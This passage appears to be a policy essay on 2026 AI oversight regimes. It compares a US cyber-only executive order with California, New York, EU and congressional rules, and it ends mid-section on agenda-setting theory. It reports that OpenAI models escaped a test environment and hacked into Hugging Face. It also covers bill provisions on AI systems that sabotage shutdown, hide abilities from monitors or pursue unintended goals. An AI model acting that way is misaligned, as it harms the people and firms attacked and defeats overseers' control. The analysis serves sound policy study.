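# Why AI oversight regimes anchor on one risk domain, and what that leaves out

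## What a trigger is, and how hacking ability became the American one

An AI oversight regime is a set of rules under which a government, or another body outside the company that built a model, examines AI models for dangers and asks for precautions against those it finds. Some regimes are laws backed by fines, and others are voluntary. Rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a crippled power grid, mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train at great expense.

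Examining a model properly takes skilled testers, secure computers and weeks of work, and developers release far more models than any agency could examine this way. So a regime needs a trigger, the condition that brings a model or its developer under the rules. A trigger might be a test score, the developer's revenue, or how the developer releases the model. A single-domain trigger depends on the model's ability in one risk domain. A general-capability trigger depends on the model's overall ability, or on a stand-in for it such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

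Once a model has met the trigger, examiners check it for a set of risks, called the scope. The trigger and scope can differ in breadth, as airport security shows. If guards stop only the passengers who set off a metal detector and search them only for weapons, the trigger and scope are both narrow. If they search the same passengers for weapons, drugs and undeclared cash, the trigger is still narrow but the scope is wide. If they stop everybody and look only for weapons, the trigger is wide and the scope is narrow. If they stop everybody and look for everything, both are wide, and the queue is very long.

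If a regime selects AI models for examination by their hacking ability alone, a model that is mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology never reaches the examiners, and adding biology to their tests would not catch it. In the same way, a metal detector misses a passenger carrying plastic explosive and no metal, however thoroughly guards search the people it flags. A gap in the scope of the examination is easier to fix, since the examiners already have the model and can run another test. Whether models with such uneven abilities exist, or are likely to, is an empirical question, and how much it matters to select on hacking alone depends heavily on the answer.

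Regulators and developers usually sort the dangers of AI into risk domains and handle each as a unit. Cyberattack covers models that break into computer systems on their own or find vulnerabilities for a human attacker. Biological weapons covers models that help someone make or spread a pathogen. Chemical weapons raise a similar fear about toxic agents, which have to be made in quantity because they do not reproduce. Loss of control means a model acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop. Persuasion covers models that shift beliefs or votes on a large scale. AI-accelerated AI research covers models that speed up the building of their successors, perhaps faster than anyone can check them.

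The United States has, since June 2026, a regime that picks out models by the first of these domains alone.

### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

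The White House had previously opposed this sort of oversight. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI early in his second term and resisted most proposals that might slow the industry, as the law firm Arnold & Porter recounted in *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026). That changed within a few weeks of the Mythos announcement. On 5 May, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the administration was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, and linked the change to models that find security flaws very quickly, Mythos first among them. A day later, Fortune reported in *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) that officials framed the new push around immediate national security risks, and much less around ethics or existential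 danger, and that Washington was coming to view frontier AI in terms of cyberwarfare and infrastructure security.

The link from Mythos to the order rests on journalists' accounts and on timing. The order mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic. It does also provide for "trusted partners" to get early access to a dangerous model so they can strengthen their defenses, which is roughly how Project Glasswing works, except that the government helps choose the partners.

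Federal testers were equipped to look at other dangers besides hacking. In May, the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had led the government's evaluation of models for national security risks. Hacking was one part of that mandate, as deBlanc-Knowles notes in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. A wider regime could have grown out of CAISI. Trump's order instead created a separate track for the cyber component, and deBlanc-Knowles warns that companies may not know which agency to work with on what.

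Trump was due to sign a first version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours before. The trade publication R&D World reports that he had just taken calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks. They objected to the 90 days the draft allowed for review, which they thought would make American companies lose ground to Chinese ones. Arnold & Porter gives a compatible account, in which Trump himself was worried about competition from Chinese models. Attendance was also a problem, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). Several chief executives were invited at the last minute and could not come, though they signaled support.

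The order that came back twelve days later was nearly the same, according to R&D World. The 90 days had become 30. In all these accounts, the dispute is over time and China. Nobody is on record as objecting that hacking was the wrong thing to test for, or that it was the only thing. Objections may have gone unrecorded, but the choice of domain seems to have been accepted without dispute.

### Section 3, step by step

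Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) scheduled it for publication three days later. The White House titled it *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which does not mention a cyber test. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to build that test: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's codebreaking and electronic spying service), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

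They had to start with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers score models. Under Section 3(a), the benchmark is classified and assesses "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The government derives a threshold from it, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate", but the public does not see the tasks or the threshold.

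The director of the NSA makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other people from the Department of War. The phrase "such a determination" is slightly ambiguous, since it could refer to where the threshold lies or to whether a given model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). On that reading, one official sets the standard and also judges models against it, and nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and that the agencies keep the final say.

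Section 3(b) is the part that touches companies. It provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners who will have early access.

In the White House text, the 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe it as a window before public release. The government therefore gets access first, the partners second and everyone else after that. The window is counted back from a planned release, so it has no start date if a company uses its model only internally.

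Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer and the word "voluntary" make the trigger unusual. Triggers normally impose duties, but a developer breaks no rule in the order if it never asks about its model, or if it asks and then keeps the model to itself.

Section 3(a) explicitly makes cyber capability the trigger. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* also describes the trigger as cyber capability, measured on a classified benchmark. The scope of the testing is less clear, because Section 3(b) sets out how long officials may have the model and on what terms of confidentiality, but not what they should test it for. Nothing in the wording stops them from spending the 30 days on biological risks, such as anthrax.

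The rest of the order, however, points to hacking. The trusted partners are meant to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Section 2 covers defending government networks, setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, finding grant money for AI that detects them and hiring security specialists. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize computer crime. The words "biological" and "chemical" do not appear in the order. Its broadest phrase, "new national security considerations", is in the statement of purpose, in a paragraph that goes on to promise an America First cybersecurity effort.

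The choice of officials also suggests a focus on one domain. The Commerce Department, through the institute that houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process but is not among those the NSA director consults on the determination. The order names no health agency at any stage, though a catch-all covers "other agencies, as appropriate". The order explicitly limits its trigger to one domain, and judging by the rest of the document, its scope is very probably limited to that domain too.

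### The export controls of June

A week after the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government was not satisfied and put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls later that month, which effectively took them off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed*. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available.

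Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, and the Commerce Department administers them for most commercial technology. An online model has foreign users from its first hour, which is presumably why a restriction on access from abroad also shut down domestic sales. The reported remedy was better security, which suggests a fear of hacking or of someone stealing the models, but it is weak evidence for either.

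The order disclaims licensing, but the disclaimer in Section 3(c) covers only that section, and Section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to departments. The government therefore had both a voluntary review for models that pass a hacking test and a compulsory power that does not depend on the test. In June it used the compulsory power, before the 60 days for building the voluntary system had run out.

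Companies already seem to be cooperating. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given officials early access to a model named 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both happened before there was a voluntary framework to join.

### The framework that the White House kept to itself

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete and on time, but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework, as Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers had expected to read it. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

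The next day, staff from the larger companies came to the White House to go through the document. They could not scan or photograph it, so the industry's knowledge of the rules depends partly on what people remember from the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that a covered frontier model is defined as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear meaning given for either phrase. Closed-source means the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on its own computers. The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download.

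On its face, that definition is broader than the order, since "national security risks" would naturally include a model that helps with nerve agents. But the trigger probably hasn't widened much. Section 3(a) still ties the designation to a cyber threshold, and a framework written to carry out the order is unlikely to replace its central test. Reporters who spoke to people familiar with the policy also kept describing it in cyber terms. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) calls it a framework for vetting cybersecurity risks, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as gauging offensive capabilities. Most likely, the loose definition is a rough guide to which companies should come forward, and the classified benchmark still determines which models are designated,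 but nobody outside can be sure without the document.

In addition to the hacking test, a second filter excludes open models. This is awkward because it leaves out the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Some American companies that work with open weights dislike the exclusion because they fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

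Companies also heard that they should submit models as close to launch as possible, and that a mix of officials would review them, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Nolan highlights the limit on employee access because many earlier proposals overlooked companies' private use of unreleased models. This limit would constrain a lab that relies on its newest model for daily work, but it would last a month at most and begin only when the company was nearly ready to release the model.

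In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. When an agent breaks into a company nobody told it to attack, the incident is both a cyberattack and a loss of control, but a test of hacking skill measures only the cyberattack risk. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. The same sources were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review the models and what counted as covered, and one of them summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean".

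Several groups pressed for the framework to be published that month. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit on 3 September and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that asked for the text. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret.

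### The accord, the task force and the position in December

The administration's next step covered more risks but involved less government. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. The article also lists the checks: an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

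The accord's trigger and scope are both wide, and the companies do the examining themselves or hire others to do it. It creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord at least shows that the White House will endorse a list that includes biology, as long as the government doesn't have to do the checking.

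Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on what agencies can do under their existing powers, according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. A single sentence of the task force's charter covers both plans against AI-enabled threats to society and the prevention of overregulation. The task force will also coordinate across the government and reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

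These reported duties do not include reviewing individual models or setting the threshold. But two of the Force's members, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, run two of the three departments that Section 3 of the order put in charge, and Clayton's regular job gives him oversight of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. If the administration wanted to add a second domain to the trigger, these officials would have to agree, and the February report would be a natural occasion for it. Nothing public suggests that they plan to do so.

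As of early December 2026, the framework still appears to be unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists reported on 9 October that it had found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Developers therefore have to ask the government whether their next model is covered.

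## What the rules say: triggers and scopes compared

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, applies once training a model has taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate that total themselves, so they don't need to ask whether the law applies, and no official runs a secret test first. Most of the other rules now in force, and most of the bills before Congress, also use training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, or some mixture of these as the trigger, and then list several dangers. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is the only rule in the table below whose trigger is a model's ability in a single risk domain.

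In the table, "mass-casualty weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column is there because developers often use their newest models in-house before releasing them, and a rule tied to release doesn't cover that period.

| Rule | Trigger | Risks in scope | Does it bind? | Who decides | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A score above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Cyberattack, very probably nothing else | No | Director of the NSA | In effect, no |
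| Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control; list left open | Yes, while in force, but only to report | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, from the planning of the training run |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; evasion of control | Yes | The developer assesses; the state attorney general enforces | Yes |
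| New York RAISE Act (duties from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Yes | The developer assesses; a new state office oversees | Yes, broadly as in California |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add models below that | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | The Act does; the Code is voluntary | European Commission | Disputed |
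| Federal testing agreements (CAISI) | The developer signs | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | No | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Testing comes before a release |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Mass-casualty and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; evasion of control | It would | Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | Yes |
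| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Computing worth over $100 million, and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Loss of control; deaths or damage the developer did not intend | It would | Department of Homeland Security | Arguably |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate bill) | Sale of an "advanced" model in the United States | Loss of control | It would | The company | Its sponsor speaks only of models sold |

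### How the 2023 order picked out models

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the closest American precedent for the June order, although Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It also set out which models the government needed to hear about, but it selected them in almost the opposite way.

They first defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities, as a large, general-purpose model that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use mass-casualty weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" came before the list, so other dangers could count too. A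 model with a dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had tried to stop users from using that ability.

Nobody can apply a definition like that without testing the model, and the government wanted to hear about training runs that companies were still planning. So the order set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department worked out something better, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the gap, but specialized biology models are much smaller than chatbots, and a threshold set for chatbots would presumably have missed nearly all of them. The drafters gave biology extra attention while still covering other domains,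 and the drafters of 2026 could have done the same for hacking.

The duties were lighter than the definition suggests. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make companies report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until official testing guidance appeared, the reports had to include any results on four subjects:

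- help for terrorists and other non-state groups in getting biological weapons;
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

Because of the word "any", this provision required a company to hand over the biology tests it had run but did not require it to run one.

Another part of the same order used a general trigger for a rule about cyber risk. Section 4.2(c) concerned foreigners who rent American cloud computers to train large models. Its legal basis was a national emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015, so the drafters had to write about models with abilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Their interim threshold for identifying those models was again 10^26 operations, this time on a computing cluster of a certain size. They used overall size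 because they had no measure of hacking to put in the text, whereas the June order measures hacking directly.

### California and the states that followed

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Frontier companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can use to check their claims. The hope is that this will give legislators enough evidence about AI risks to write better laws later.

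Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on the model when the model is released. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments in the release report. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, which covers the period before release that a release-based rule misses. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

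The definition of catastrophic risk sets the scope. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon; a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, by a model acting with no meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

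That definition treats hacking oddly. An incident qualifies if an AI agent shuts down a power grid on its own initiative, but seemingly not if a human attacker uses the same model as an assistant and stays in charge throughout, because the list of weapons includes no cyber weapon. Yet skilled help for human attackers is a large part of what worried Washington about Mythos. So although SB 53 and the June order both cover "cyber", a developer could comply fully with California's law without assessing the danger that prompted the federal order.

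Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, so the loss-of-control clause would probably not have required a report, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have.

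The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law, and the amended version has no such bar. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues note that Illinois has also adopted a framework modeled on California's.

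According to the same report, California still has to settle some matters, including which companies the law should cover. A numerical trigger is easier to apply than a classified benchmark, but someone still has to decide which operations to count and whose revenue to add up.

### The European Union's longer list

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings special duties. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks the abilities the threshold is meant to indicate. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The European trigger is therefore general capability, with compute as the default measure. The developer must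 notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may well be before training ends.

A developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers models that distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It roughly matches the domain of persuasion, which none of the American rules in the table mentions.

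Signatories must also look for risks beyond those four, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider in that search. The European rules therefore mention AI-accelerated research, but as a possible source of danger rather than as one of the four compulsory subjects.

No company has to sign the Code. Meta refused in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so.

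It is unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company runs only for its own staff in California. The Act's duties generally apply once a developer places a model on the European market. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, exempts models used for purely internal processes, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves.

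### Federal testers who also look at biology

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The program began under Biden, when the center had a different name, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024.

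These agreements have no capability trigger. A developer is covered once it signs, so a model with little hacking ability can fall below the NSA's threshold and still undergo a federal biology test before launch, provided both sides keep to the agreement. The June order therefore doesn't show that the federal government has stopped examining biological and chemical risks.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the two channels to overlap. CAISI has much of the government's technical expertise, and assessments under the order may build on its earlier evaluations. But the channels have different consequences. If CAISI's testers found that a model gave excellent advice on making nerve agents, nothing in the order would turn that finding into a designation. The testers could warn the developer and their own superiors, but they could not delay the release under the agreement. Anybody who wanted to stop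 it would have to use another power, as the government did with export controls in June.

The program is also easier to undo than a statute. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a secretary who thought biology was a distraction could drop it from the center's work without a vote.

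### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several wider regimes, but Congress has enacted none of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had no consensus on a federal framework, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Little had changed by mid-September, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills under consideration and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

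The most developed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced on 23 July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It adopts California's structure and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nearly the same three kinds of incident. But it adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, so a model that helps a human hacker cause a catastrophe would fall within scope. It also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

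Duties would rise with size. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report with each model release and report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal license, to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That standard is sensible in principle, but two verifiers would probably reach different estimates of both the benefits and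 the risk.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally and then for 90 days at a time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the bill had been law in June, the government probably could not have used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of catastrophic risk, though it might have found another reason to use them.

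Two features could make the federal regime narrower than it looks. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. It would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, those models would fall below the threshold.

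Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". The bill lists several: a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability or action from its monitors, pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.

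The size test determines which companies the bill covers, but the emergency power depends on what a system has done, not what it can do. A model that hid from its monitors would trigger the power even if it were mediocre at hacking, while a superb hacking model that did exactly as it was told would not. No capability test, for hacking or anything else, identifies models on that basis. The department would still act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, even though the law is about loss of control.

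The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is reasonable in itself, because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose. But the Hugging Face break-in began when an OpenAI model got out of a test environment, and on the reading in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, a repeat would not appear to trigger the emergency power. That reading is open to dispute, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model inside another company's computers has left that environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before another incident.

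The AI Kill Switch Act is also unclear about in-house models. The Act applies to a company because of a system it sells, but the company's duties then extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model of the same size. A company that sold nothing would not be covered.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. Kennedy's worst case is a model that improves itself until nobody can control it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can stop, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports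 Paul's worry that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. They disagreed over the trigger, but neither suggested basing it on hacking ability.

The sponsors disagree mainly about who should hold the power. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) compare the three bills in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*. Lieu and Moran would give the power to Homeland Security, Kennedy to private companies, and Obernolte and Trahan to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, to keep AI governance from being "buried inside the national security apparatus". Fidler and Kristoffersen also warn that the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for thinking through hard policy choices. The June order is open to that criticism. Once drafters have called a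 problem a cyber problem, the NSA and CISA look like the natural agencies to run it, and people who work on pandemics have no obvious role.

Two other Senate proposals would change current rules more. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to submit to testing by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill would combine a general trigger with compulsory examination by the government, which no American rule now in force does.

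The other is a draft that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating in the autumn. Semafor quotes Cruz as saying it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar described it more broadly, as guardrails against the risks of AI systems. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes what seems to be the same draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws. If Cruz's description is accurate, Congress would anchor on a different pair of domains from the White House. Together they would cover more risks, but loss of control might be left out of both, and the draft would override the state laws that do cover it.

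### One model under all the rules

To see how the rules in force combine, suppose a company earns $2 billion a year and has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at virology. It plans to sell the model worldwide in December 2026.

The June order requires nothing of the company and gives officials no process for examining the model. In California, the company must assess, under its own published framework, whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It must also summarize the result in its release report and tell the state about the risks of using the model in-house. To offer the model in the European market, it must notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks. If it has signed the Code, those risks include manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. If it has an agreement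 with CAISI, federal staff may test the model's virology skills before launch.

A model's virology capabilities do get examined, but in the United States only the company that wants to sell the model has a legal duty to examine them. California requires every developer above a certain size to assess its own models and report the results. Federal officials test models thoroughly, but only when developers volunteer them. Of the rules now in force, only the EU's combine a wide trigger, a wide scope and a power for the authorities to examine models themselves.

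If the company in this example had trained a model with the same virology ability using 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would have been below California's threshold, and below New York's when that law takes effect, but still above the European one. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and a difference of half a power of ten can decide whether a company has any American duties toward a model.

### Duties and conduct

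These rules set out what developers must do, which may differ from what they actually do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. One company could test for biological risk with a week of expert laboratory work and another with an afternoon of multiple-choice questions, and both could be within the law. In Europe, the Code calls for more detail, but a company's signature is a promise made in 2025 and doesn't show how carefully the company tested its latest model.

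Companies also sometimes do more than the rules require. OpenAI and Google cooperated with officials in July though no rule made them, but they may have felt they had little choice, since the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. Executive Order 14110 required companies to file reports covering four subjects, but the reports went to the Commerce Department and not to the public, so the order doesn't show whether any company tested all four. The test results that developers publish with their models are the place to check that, and to check whether developers that list several dangers put comparable work into each.

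## Why regimes settle on one domain: politics and incentive theory

The June order's drafters could have copied a longer list of dangers from the revoked 2023 order, California's law or the European Code. No drafting record is public, so we can only test each explanation for why they chose hacking by looking for evidence against it. Economists have had a model since 1991 that applies to how this choice affects developers' incentives.

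### A striking event

Political scientists usually begin with John Kingdon's 1984 book on how problems reach a government's agenda, summarized in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described three streams: problems competing for attention; policies that somebody has already worked out; and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials take the public mood to be. Occasionally the streams meet and open a window for new policy, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. Problems seldom get that far on their merits. They need what Kingdon called "a little push" from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He named such a push a focusing event.

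Birkland has argued that this covers too much, and Birkland's 1997 definition is narrower. It describes a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. The event harms an identifiable place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

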